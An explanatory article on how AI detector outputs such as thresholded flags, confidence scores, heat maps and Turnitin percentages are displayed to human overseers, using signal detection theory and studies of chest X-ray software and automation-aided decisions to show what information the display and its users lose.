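# How AI Detector Flags, Confidence Scores and Saliency Maps Are Shown to Human Overseers, and What the Display Loses

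## What human overseers are shown and how information can be lost

Many organisations pair an automated detector with a person who makes the final decision. For example, a hospital runs software over its X-rays and a doctor reads the result, or a platform scores uploaded pictures and a moderator decides which ones stay up. A detector here is an automated system that scores items for the presence of a target, such as a tumour, a fake image or a false statement. The overseer is the person who must decide whether an item, or an AI system's output, is acceptable, and who can act on that decision. Designers usually convert the detector's output into a red mark, a rounded percentage or a patch of colour over a picture before overseers see it. Some information is lost in this conversion, and overseers don't use some of the information that is displayed.

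### From the X-ray to the decision

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) describes a 25-year-old man who came to a Turkish emergency department short of breath. Within two minutes of his chest X-ray, the commercial program hChestXR flagged a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) with a confidence of 91 out of 100. A CT scan 71 minutes later confirmed it. An emergency physician who later read the same X-ray for the study, without the program's output, saw no pneumothorax.

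hChestXR uses a deep-learning model to give each chest X-ray eight scores, one for each abnormality it looks for. The manufacturer does not disclose the model's design or training data. The program marks an abnormality only if its score is above 50, a threshold the manufacturer fixed. It then draws a coloured box over part of the chest, with a number beside it, in the viewer that the emergency physicians use.

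The score is the graded number a detector computes before anyone applies a threshold. The flag is the yes-or-no mark that appears when the score passes the threshold. A confidence score is a number or phrase, such as 91, shown to the overseer as the detector's certainty. It is well calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right, so that about 91 in 100 findings marked "91" are real. Thresholding, rounding, scaling and colouring are display transformations, which change the detector's numbers between the model and the screen.

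Thresholds differ from product to product. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* covers three commercial chest X-ray programs that report both a score and a yes-or-no result for each abnormality. It gives the companies' recommended cut-offs as 15 on a scale of 100 for one program and 0.5 on a scale of 1 for another. Someone who sees only a score can tell little from it without knowing which product it came from.

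### Where attribution values come from

The box in the Turkish case marks where the finding is, whereas a saliency map shows attribution values, which are numbers representing the contribution of each pixel, region or word to the model's output. There are many ways to calculate these values, and two simple ones illustrate the idea.

Suppose a hypothetical detector gives an X-ray a score of 0.80 for pneumothorax. The gradient at a pixel is the rate at which the score changes for a very small change in that pixel's brightness. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 would raise the score to 0.806, the gradient there is 0.006 ÷ 0.01, or 0.6, which can serve as the pixel's attribution value. A pixel whose brightness doesn't affect the score gets 0. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all the pixels, so there is no need to change them one at a time.

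Occlusion, a cruder method, covers a square of the picture with grey, runs the detector again and measures how far the score falls. If covering the top of the left lung lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.35, that square gets a value of 0.45. If covering the shoulder lowers it to 0.79, that square gets 0.01.

A map based on gradients and a map made by covering parts of the image can disagree about the same picture. If a detector already gives an X-ray a score of 0.99, a tiny change to any pixel along the lung's edge may barely change the score, so the gradients there are close to zero, even though covering the whole edge would drop the score to 0.20. Both maps show what affects the score, which may not be a sign of disease. If a model relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the film, an accurate map will highlight the label.

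Software then smooths, cuts off and colours the values to make a picture, which can look just like one that means something else. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023) tested a chest X-ray program whose "heat map" runs from blue to red according to the confidence score (*Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*). A reader who thought the red marked the pixels that drove the model's answer would be misreading it.

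### Hits, false alarms and the response criterion

To say how well an overseer does with any of these displays, one needs a way to keep two things apart: how well someone separates targets from non-targets, and how ready they are to say yes. Signal detection theory provides it. A hit is a yes when the target is there, a miss is a no when it is there, and a false alarm is a yes when it is absent. Sensitivity, written d', is

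d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means guessing. The response criterion is how much evidence someone requires before saying yes. One common measure is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is zero for someone with no leaning either way and rises as they become more reluctant. (Medical papers use "sensitivity" for the plain hit rate, and "specificity" for one minus the false-alarm rate.)

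Damar and Yaman published the counts for 920 patients who had both an X-ray and a CT scan, treating the CT report as correct. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts using the formulas above.

| Finding | Reader | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | hChestXR | 178 | 39 | 30 | 673 | 2.64 | 0.40 |
| Pleural effusion | Physician | 155 | 62 | 59 | 644 | 1.95 | 0.41 |
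| Lung opacity | hChestXR | 189 | 60 | 29 | 642 | 2.42 | 0.51 |
| Lung opacity | Physician | 190 | 59 | 95 | 576 | 1.79 | 0.18 |

For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), the program's hit rate was 178/217, or 82%, and its false-alarm rate was 30/703, or 4.3%. That gives d' = 0.92 − (−1.72) = 2.64. The physician had almost the same criterion but a lower d', so the program was better at distinguishing cases with effusion from cases without it. For lung opacity, the physician matched the program's hit rate almost exactly, but did so by saying yes more readily, with three times the false alarms. The hit rates alone don't show that difference. The table is weak evidence about doctors in general because it covers only one physician, who worked without the patient's history or earlier images.

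A detector's threshold is also a response criterion. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* cites a study of the tuberculosis program qXR in rural Nigeria in which lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 raised the false-alarm rate from 37% to 70%, without any change to the model. In the standard version of the theory, where the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows two bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold raises or lowers hits and false alarms together and does not change d'.

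To interpret a flag, an overseer also needs to know the prevalence, which is the share of items that contain the target. Pleural effusion was present in 23.6% of the Turkish group, and 178 of the program's 208 flags for it were right, about 86%. Suppose the same program, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, ran on 1,000 people of whom 20 had an effusion. It would produce about 16 hits and 42 false alarms, so only 28% of its flags would be right, although the box on the screen would look the same as it did for the Turkish group.

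### Two kinds of loss

A second patient in the same study, a 58-year-old man with a cough, had atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. The physician spotted it, but hChestXR did not flag it. The program's score was 50 or below, but the system does not make scores in that range accessible, so it could have been 49 or 2. This is loss in the display, which occurs when a display transformation removes information relevant to a decision. Even a careful, well-trained overseer cannot read the missing score from the display.

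Loss in use is the opposite situation, where the screen shows the information needed for a decision but the person's decision does not improve. A study by Hong and colleagues is a fairly clear example. Five trainee radiologists read 249 emergency chest X-rays from 2017 with the output of a commercial detector (Lunit INSIGHT, version 2). They read every X-ray in three formats, at least a month apart: an outline with the confidence score as a number, a heat map coloured by that score, and both together. The trainees caught 68.2% of the abnormal X-rays with the outline and number and 71.5% with both formats together, while false alarms stayed at about 11% in all three formats. As the paper describes the formats, the colour repeats the score, so the trainees could have caught the additional abnormal X-rays with the outline and number alone, but they did not. The difference is small, and the study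 included only five trainees at one Korean hospital.

In the same experiment, the detector alone caught 84.6% of the abnormal X-rays, far more than the trainees who were looking at its marks. Hong and colleagues correctly conclude that readers rejected a substantial share of correct detections. But the detector alone also had a false-alarm rate of 30%, and the readers rejected most of those false marks too. On d', a measure of how well abnormal X-rays are distinguished from normal ones, the detector scores roughly 1.55 and the assisted readers 1.7 to 1.8. These estimates are loose because a hit in this study also required naming the right abnormality. Much of the gap in detection seems to come from readers using a stricter criterion for calling an X-ray abnormal, which is not in itself a loss of information.

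The remedy depends on how the information was lost. Training overseers cannot recover a score that was never displayed, and displaying a second number may not help someone who already ignores the first.

### Why a poorer display can still be the better one

Processing a score cannot add information about the target, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Anyone who has the score can work out the flag from it and follow any decision rule based on the flag, so they can decide at least as well with the score as with the flag, and sometimes better. The same argument covers rounding, colouring and any other transformation of the score alone. It does not cover a display that adds new information, such as the detector's track record at that hospital.

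The inequality describes what an ideal reader with unlimited time could extract, but real overseers have a queue of cases. If designers took it as advice, they would have no reason to show even the detector's score, which is computed from the X-ray and so adds nothing for a perfect reader. Yet a specialist with ten years of experience missed the man's pneumothorax, even though the evidence was on his film.

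*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers graded by OpenAI's o4-mini model, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about narrower approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases. A display that hid most of the material and put the borderline answers at the top would show less information but might well lead to more corrected grades, although the workshops did not measure that.

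### Three tasks for one display

How good a display is also depends on the overseer's task. The overseer may be trying to find the target, for example by deciding whether a patient has a pneumothorax. They may instead be judging whether the detector is right on a particular item, or whether it is sound in general and should be running in the hospital at all.

Signal detection applies to each of them, but the "target" differs. For someone checking the detector's answers, the target is a detector mistake, which can be rare. hChestXR was wrong about pneumothorax in 8 of 920 patients, with 2 false alarms and 6 misses. A person could go through all 61 flags, which include the 2 false alarms, in a morning. But the 6 misses are among 859 X-rays shown without a pneumothorax flag or score, so nothing on the screen suggests which to look at again.

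The hChestXR display therefore serves the first task reasonably well, since a box marks the suspicious area and leaving out the low scores keeps the picture clear. But leaving them out makes the third task harder. Damar and Yaman could not check the program's calibration or try other thresholds, so they could not tell whether its balance of misses and false alarms came from the model or from the cut-off at 50. Colour may involve a similar trade-off. Hong and colleagues suggest that a heat map draws the eye quickly to a finding but may lead readers to neglect marks in low-confidence colours, and that this is risky because the detector's confidence does not properly reflect the probability of disease. They did not directly test whether readers neglect these marks.

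### What oversight requires of the display

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. In its account, oversight succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Information lost in the display is unavailable to the overseer, while information lost in use is available but goes unnoticed or is misinterpreted. The paper also separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, such as a developer watching for a decline in performance over many cases. These two roles need different things on the screen.

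*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text consolidated as at 27 July 2026, requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The article sets no hit rate or false-alarm rate for overseers to reach, and a person can be aware of a bias without resisting it. A legal summary in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, notes that the Act contains few specifications for technical design. The system's provider chooses the oversight measures, and the organisation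 that deploys it assigns competent people. Providers cannot rely on confidence scores alone, because *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) found the reported benefits of showing them inconsistent.

These requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I. A chest X-ray detector would normally fall in the second group because it is a medical device. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

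## Turning a detector's score into a flag

Thresholding is a good display transformation to start with because we can calculate exactly what an ideal overseer loses by seeing only the flag instead of the score. The chest X-ray program hChestXR, for example, applies a threshold at a score of 50.

### What the threshold throws away

Suppose a detector with a d' of 3 screens a batch of items, half of which contain the target. Its score is perfectly calibrated, so 54% of the items it scores at 54% contain the target, and it flags everything above 50%. It therefore flags 93.3% of the items that contain the target and 6.7% of the rest. An overseer who knows this but sees only the flags should give every flagged item a 93.3% chance of containing the target, and every unflagged item a 6.7% chance.

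| Item | Score | Display | Chance of a target, going by the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | No flag | 6.7% |
| B | 46% | No flag | 6.7% |
| C | 54% | Flag | 93.3% |
| D | 99.8% | Flag | 93.3% |

B and C are nearly identical, but the display makes them look like opposites. C and D look the same, though C is close to a coin toss and D is almost certain. The 93.3% figure is correct as an average over all flagged items, but it is little help to someone deciding about C.

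The difference can change the decision. Suppose the overseer's own look at item C gives odds of 7.4 to 1 against a target. A score of 54% is very weak evidence for a target, so an overseer who saw it would put the odds at about 6.3 to 1 against and answer no. A flag implies odds of about 14 to 1 in favour (93.3 ÷ 6.7). Combined with the overseer's own odds, that gives 1.9 to 1 in favour, so the same overseer would answer yes. The overseer reasons correctly both times, but the answer based on the flag is probably wrong.

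### The best use of a score

Signal detection theory can estimate how well a person and a detector could do together if the person saw the full score. It treats each of them as receiving one number per item, called their evidence. This evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +d'/2 for targets and −d'/2 for other items. The estimate here also assumes that their errors are independent, so that among targets (or among non-targets) the person's evidence does not help predict the detector's.

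For evidence x, the likelihood ratio is the height of the target curve at x divided by the height of the other curve. With these two curves it works out as e^(d'x), so its logarithm is simply d' times x. Logarithms of independent evidence add up. If x is the person's evidence and y is the detector's, the total is

S = d'human × x + d'detector × y.

Each source therefore gets a weight equal to its own d'. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call this the optimal weighting model. For targets, S averages ½(d'human² + d'detector²), and for other items it averages minus that amount, so the gap between the averages is d'human² + d'detector². The variance of S is also d'human² + d'detector², because x and y each have a variance of 1. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

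team d' = √(d'human² + d'detector²).

For a person with a d' of 2 and a detector with a d' of 3, the combined d' is √13, or about 3.61. If half the items are targets and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule is to answer yes when S is above zero. The share of correct answers is then Φ(3.61/2), or 96.4%, where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Working alone, the person would get 84.1% right and the detector 93.3%.

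The formula gives an upper limit on the benefit. Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that a person and an aid often receive correlated information, which reduces the benefit. For example, a doctor and a program reading the same blurred film will tend to miss the same faint lesion. In experiments, people also usually combine the two sources less well than the formula allows.

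### The best use of a flag

With a flag, the overseer knows only whether the score y passed the cut-off, not its value. The standard account of what to do next is the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. The overseer still examines the item, but requires less evidence to say yes after a flag and more when there is no flag.

If the same detector's cut-off is halfway between its two curves, it flags Φ(1.5), or 93.3%, of the targets and 6.7% of the other items. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 13.97. The log likelihood ratio is 2.64 for a flag and −2.64 for no flag. The same person's own evidence adds 2x, so after a flag they should say yes if 2x + 2.64 is above zero, or x is above −1.32. Without a flag, they should say yes only if x is above +1.32. Without the detector, their criterion would be 0.

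For targets, x is centred on +1. The person will therefore say yes to Φ(2.32), or 99.0%, of the flagged targets and Φ(−0.32), or 37.5%, of the unflagged ones. The team's hit rate is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often each case arises:

hits = 0.933 × 0.990 + 0.067 × 0.375 = 0.949.

For other items, x is centred on −1, and the person says yes to 62.5% of the flagged ones and 1.0% of the unflagged ones:

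false alarms = 0.067 × 0.625 + 0.933 × 0.010 = 0.051.

The team classifies 94.9% of items correctly, and its d' is z(0.949) − z(0.051), or about 3.265. An ideal overseer would make about 51 errors per 1,000 items with the flag and 36 with the score.

Meyer and Kuchar ran this calculation for many pairs of abilities. If the person and the detector both have a d' of 1, the best team d' is about 1.30 with a flag and 1.41 with a score. If the detector's d' is 2 instead, the best team d' is 2.24 with a score but only 2.06 with a flag, so with the flag the person adds almost nothing. They also fitted a shortcut formula to their results, but it gives 3.35 for the example here, which is too high.

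### What a flag means when targets are rare

Half the items in that example were targets, which is far from typical. Suppose instead that only 1% of 10,000 items are targets, and that the detector has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 other items, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are right. If half the items were targets, about 95% of its flags would be right.

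In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds of a target by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 1 become 18 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. As Meyer and Kuchar note, the distance between the overseer's two criteria should therefore depend only on the detector. Prevalence and the severity of each kind of error move both criteria up or down together. When targets are rare, an ideal overseer needs fairly strong evidence of their own even after a flag.

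People who write guidance for overseers can misread a detector's false-positive rate, which is the share of human-written essays it wrongly flags. Turnitin, which sells software that estimates how much of a student's essay came from an AI system, has put its rate at less than 1% for documents with over 20% AI writing. A 2024 copy of the University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin* takes a 1% rate to mean that about 1 in 100 claims of AI use will be false. The share of false claims can be much higher, because it also depends on how many essays were AI-written. Suppose 500 of 10,000 essays were AI-written, and a detector flagged 80% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 400 AI-written essays and 95 human-written ones, so about 19 in 100 claims would be false. That share would rise to 100% if no student had used AI.

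### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on a detector's flag, from reliance, which is not acting when there is no flag. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) measures both as shifts in the response criterion from its level in unaided work. Compliance is how far the criterion falls after a flag, and reliance is how far it rises when there is no flag. Both are 1.32 for the ideal overseer in the worked example.

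Lowering a detector's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. If designers lower this detector's threshold by 0.75 standard deviations, it flags 98.8% of the targets but also 22.7% of the other items. A flag then multiplies the odds that an item is a target by only 4.4 instead of 14, while the absence of a flag divides them by 63. The ideal overseer's compliance drops to 0.74 and reliance rises to 2.07. Designers often choose low thresholds because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. However, people who have seen many false alarms can start to respond slowly or stop responding, which is known as the "cry-wolf" effect.

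In their 2007 paper *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe tested the trade-off between false alarms and misses with two groups of 12 student pilots. The pilots steered a cursor with a joystick while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. A simulated alert, correct about 75% of the time, warned them of these conflicts. It made equal numbers of false alarms and misses for the first group, and four false alarms for every miss for the second. The second group responded about a second more slowly in some conditions, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but it detected conflicts far better, with a d' of 3.38 against 1.89, and steered more accurately.

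Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement, and some of it may not be due to the threshold, since the two settings were tested on different pilots in separate experiments. The trade-off between compliance and reliance was also unclear, because response times with a plain yes-or-no alert suggested that the second group did more of both. About half the aircraft in the task were real conflicts, so roughly 70% of the second group's alerts were true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefit would hold in settings where most alerts are false.

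### When a flag makes decisions worse

An ideal overseer never does worse for receiving a flag, because they give it the weight it deserves, even if that is none, but a real overseer may give it the wrong weight and do worse than they would have without it. The table below compares several ways of deciding for the person with a d' of 2 and the detector with a d' of 3, again with half the items as targets.

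| Way of deciding | Hits | False alarms | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Detector's flag alone | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Person with score, ideal weighting | 96.4% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| Person with flag, ideal shift in criterion | 94.9% | 5.1% | 94.9% |
| Person with flag, half the ideal shift | 93.0% | 7.0% | 93.0% |
| Yes if either the person or the detector says yes | 98.9% | 21.5% | 88.7% |

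Someone who shifts their criterion half as far as they should makes slightly more errors than the flag alone. Meyer and Kuchar report that people in experiments often shift too little. The "either one" rule misses very few targets, but its overall accuracy is exactly what the team would get by tossing a coin whenever the person and the detector disagreed. The rule makes sense only if misses are much more harmful than false alarms.

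In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer had 60 students at Tel Aviv University sort rectangles into "intact" and "defective" by height, with a red or green cue from a simulated detector. For half the students, the heights overlapped so much that the best possible unaided sensitivity (d') was 1. With a detector whose d' was 2.3, these students reached only 2.0, so they would have done better to always follow the cue. The gap between the criteria they used after red and green cues was 2.0, about half the ideal 3.9.

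The opposite danger is a detector that performs worse than the person using it. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students at the same university a similar task, and half of them worked with a weak simulated detector (d' of 1.05). On their own, the students averaged about 1.79. With the detector's cues they averaged 1.6, a statistically significant drop, and telling them after each decision whether they had been right made no difference. Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that the students should have ignored the detector.

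That conclusion seems too strong. An ideal user of this weak detector would have reached a d' of nearly 2.0 by the contingent criterion calculation, provided the detector's errors were independent of the student's. The ideal shift was about 0.47 in each direction. The students' average compliance was 0.5 to 0.6 and their average reliance 0.2 to 0.5, so on average they do not seem to have given the cues far too much weight. They may have examined the items less carefully once they had a cue, or they may have got tired. Everyone did 60 unaided trials first and 200 aided trials later, and no group did the second block unaided. The experiment shows that performance fell once the students had the detector, but it is weaker evidence that the detector caused the fall.

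Meyer and Kuchar add that an aid may be worth having for other reasons, such as saving effort, even if it doesn't improve detection.

### What people infer from a missing flag

In the example with 1% prevalence, the detector leaves 9,415 items unflagged, and 10 of them are targets. A missing flag lowers the chance of a target from 1% to about 0.1%, so an overseer is right to find it reassuring. The overseer has less reason to be reassured if they can't tell whether the detector checked the item.

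Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested whether putting warnings on some false news headlines makes the headlines without warnings seem more accurate. This is indirect evidence about overseers and detectors, because human fact-checkers had judged the headlines and the participants were members of the public recruited online. In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated 12 true and 12 false headlines in the summer of 2017. A control group saw no warnings, while the others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a warning, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The rise was about a third as large as the fall. Of the participants asked about headlines without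 a warning, 21.5% thought that fact-checkers had verified them.

In the second study, from 2019, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing each headline. Three-quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp, which cut willingness to share them from 29.8% to 16.1%. Willingness to share the unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2%. In a third group, which also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines, willingness to share the unstamped false headlines fell slightly instead of rising.

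David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference "is actually perfectly rational". In the second study, 16 of the 20 headlines without a "FALSE" stamp were true, so a missing stamp should have raised a reader's estimate of the chance that a headline was true from 50% to 80%. The harm came from the other four, which were false but also unstamped. Once the researchers added "TRUE" stamps, half of the remaining unstamped headlines were true, so a missing stamp no longer carried any information.

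Even when a detector runs on every item, unlike a fact-checker who gets to only some, its software may show the same blank space for an item that scored low and one the detector failed to process. Designers can easily fix this by marking the items the detector has checked.

### Turnitin's hidden low scores

Turnitin's display distinguishes essays the software did not process from those it did, but deliberately hides low scores. Turnitin's current guide, *Using the AI Writing Report*, lists separate displays for a report that is still loading, a processing error, an unsuitable file and a submission made while detection was switched off. If the software did process the essay, the instructor sees 0%, a figure from 20% to 100%, or an asterisk (*%), which stands for any score from 1% to 19%. When the asterisk appears, the report highlights no text.

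Turnitin's percentage is the share of the essay's ordinary prose that the model classifies as likely AI-generated, not a confidence score. According to a 2024 copy of Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection Capabilities*, the software splits the essay into overlapping segments of a few hundred words and gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1. In an example in the Liverpool guidance, only segments with scores above 0.8 are highlighted. The display therefore depends on at least two thresholds, one for pieces of text and another for the whole essay. In an essay with 2,000 words of ordinary prose, 20 words can move the percentage from 19%, where the instructor sees only an asterisk, to 20%, where the instructor sees highlighted passages.

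Turnitin introduced the asterisk soon after it launched the detector in April 2023. At first the asterisk appeared next to the low score, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). It now replaces the score, although reports from before 8 July 2024 may still show the number. Just over nine-tenths of the 38.5 million submissions in the first six weeks scored between 0% and 19%, the range the rule affects.

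The company's reason is that false positives are more common at low percentages, though the guide doesn't quantify the difference. An ideal overseer could see the low scores and give them less weight. An instructor who already doubts an essay might want to know whether the score was 2% or 18%, and which paragraphs the software flagged. But if instructors tend to treat "12% AI" beside a student's name as an accusation, hiding the number could prevent more mistakes than it causes.

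## Showing people a confidence score

In several laboratory tests, people who saw a graded score did no better than people who saw only a flag. In theory, an instructor who could see the 18% score behind an asterisk would decide at least as well as one who saw only the asterisk.

### The dot experiments

Bartlett and McCarley compared the two displays in three experiments at Flinders University, each with 36 to 40 adults. Participants judged whether an image made of random blue and orange dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The task was hard because each dot had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. A simulated detector with a d' of 3 assisted them on half the test images. It was right 93% of the time, and the instructions included this figure.

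In the first experiment, participants saw the detector's answer and a rating before each image, such as "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". They knew that a higher rating meant the detector was more likely to be right. A new group in the second experiment saw only the colour. The third experiment repeated the first with a points system. In all three, participants learned after each image whether they were right.

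| Experiment | Display | Hits, alone and aided | False alarms, alone and aided | Gain in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour and rating | 82%, 90% | 14%, 10% | 0.48 |
| 2 | Colour only | 83%, 89% | 13%, 8% | 0.55 |
| 3 | Colour and rating, with points | 82%, 90% | 14%, 10% | 0.58 |

A hit here means calling an orange image orange. The detector alone had a hit rate of about 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 7%, so participants would have done better by copying its answer every time.

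The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the ratings. In the first two experiments, the gain in d' was 0.07 larger without ratings than with them, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.27 to 0.41. Even ideal use of the ratings would have added only about 0.31 to what ideal use of the colour could achieve. The experiments do establish that participants with ratings fell far short of the ideal, by about 1.0 in d'.

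Nobody can do the ideal calculation in their head, but a much simpler rule would have worked. Suppose a person with a d' of 2 follows this detector whenever its rating is above 0.5 and trusts their own eyes on the remaining 14% or so of images. They would get 95.6% right, slightly more than the 94.9% from ideal use of a flag. The participants got about 90% right. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that they ignored the ratings to save effort, which would make this a loss in use.

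### Coin flips and probability matching

To find out how badly people were using the detector, Bartlett and McCarley compared their performance with several fixed rules for combining two opinions. In one, the coin-flip model, the person keeps any answer the detector agrees with and tosses a coin when they disagree. The team's hit and false-alarm rates are then the averages of the person's and the detector's rates. With the first experiment's figures, the model gives 88% hits and 10% false alarms.

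Probability matching is similar, except that the person sides with the detector as often as the detector is right, which here is 93% of the time. In simple betting tasks, people often choose an option on about 70% of rounds if it wins 70% of the time, although they would win more by choosing it every time. This model predicts about 93% hits and 7% false alarms.

The table shows how each model's prediction for d' differed from what people achieved, with all three experiments combined.

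| Way of combining the two opinions | Predicted d' minus actual d' |
|---|---|
| Ideal weighting of the score | +1.00 |
| Equal weighting of the score and own evidence | +0.92 |
| Ideal shift in criterion after a flag | +0.69 |
| Going by whichever is better, person or detector | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest, but people may not have been using it, because quite different strategies can produce the same d'. Someone who sides with the detector in 93% of disagreements will almost always say "orange" after it says orange and "blue" after it says blue. Their response criterion should therefore shift by about 4.0 between the two cases in the first experiment, but the actual shift was 1.26. Coin flipping predicts a shift of about 1.7, which is also too large.

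Bartlett and McCarley then fitted two more flexible models but could not tell from the data which was right. In one, people shift their criterion in the right direction but only about half as far as they should. In the other, each person defers to the detector at a fixed personal rate. The second model fitted well only if those rates were spread evenly between never and always, which they found implausible, so they lean towards the first. A designer can still use the benchmark to forecast roughly how well a person and a detector will do together.

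*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the poor use of a 93%-reliable detector in a task closer to real screening work than coloured dots. It used X-ray images of bags, some of which contained a knife. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that teams of a person and a detector were substantially less efficient at combining opinions than pairs of people.

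### Other formats and other detectors

A rating of 2.14 is hard to interpret. It multiplies the odds that this detector's answer is right by about 600, while a rating of 0.2 multiplies them by only 1.8. If half the images are orange, the answer has a 99.8% chance of being right at the higher rating and a 65% chance at the lower one. Participants might have used the ratings if they had known this.

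*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested that idea with the same kind of dot images and another 93%-reliable detector. Some participants saw the raw value, while others saw a likelihood ratio (such as 39:1) or a confidence rating. In another experiment, participants saw a verbal expression of confidence, alone or with a visual one. Performance was similar in every format and again matched some of the least efficient models. A likelihood ratio is the quantity an ideal overseer needs, so poor wording or awkward units cannot fully explain the inefficiency.

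Ignoring a detector hurts performance more when the detector is more accurate. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people detectors that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better detectors improved people's performance and the 60% one did not. But people performed close to the ideal with the 60% detector and far below it with the 96% one.

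The reason follows from the formula for ideal use of a score. A detector that is right 60% of the time has a d' of about 0.5, and adding it to a person with a d' of 2 raises the best possible d' only to 2.06, so someone who ignores it loses almost nothing. A 96% detector has a d' of 3.5 and could raise the team to about 4.0, so underusing it loses a great deal. When an organisation upgrades its detector, overseers may therefore capture only part of the improvement.

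### Where graded alarms helped

Some experiments have found graded alarms better than plain ones. Bartlett and McCarley cite Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), whose system had four levels, from no alarm to an urgent one. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe work by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) on alarms that added "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit in their cockpit study. Bartlett and McCarley also list an experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) as failing to find the benefit, although Tatasciore and colleagues list it as a success.

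The difference in results seems to depend more on what people were doing than on the format of the score. The successful alarms had a few named levels instead of a continuous number, but verbal labels did not help the people judging dots. Participants in the 1988 and 2014 alarm studies had several tasks to do at once, so a middle level could help them decide which alerts deserved a closer look. In the dot task, everyone looked at every image anyway. If this is right, graded scores help mainly with dividing attention, and an overseer with a long queue may benefit more than one who must study every item.

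People can also use a confidence label without gaining from it. Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 undergraduates choose vehicles for simulated missions with a recommender that was right 75% of the time. About half of them saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These participants accepted less advice when the recommender was only somewhat confident, so they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. Overall, the labels neither helped nor harmed. The same paper describes a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which a confidence display reduced pilots' automation bias about ice on the aircraft. But many pilots said they did the opposite of any low-confidence advice. With two options and a calibrated confidence of 60%, doing the opposite is wrong 60% of the time.

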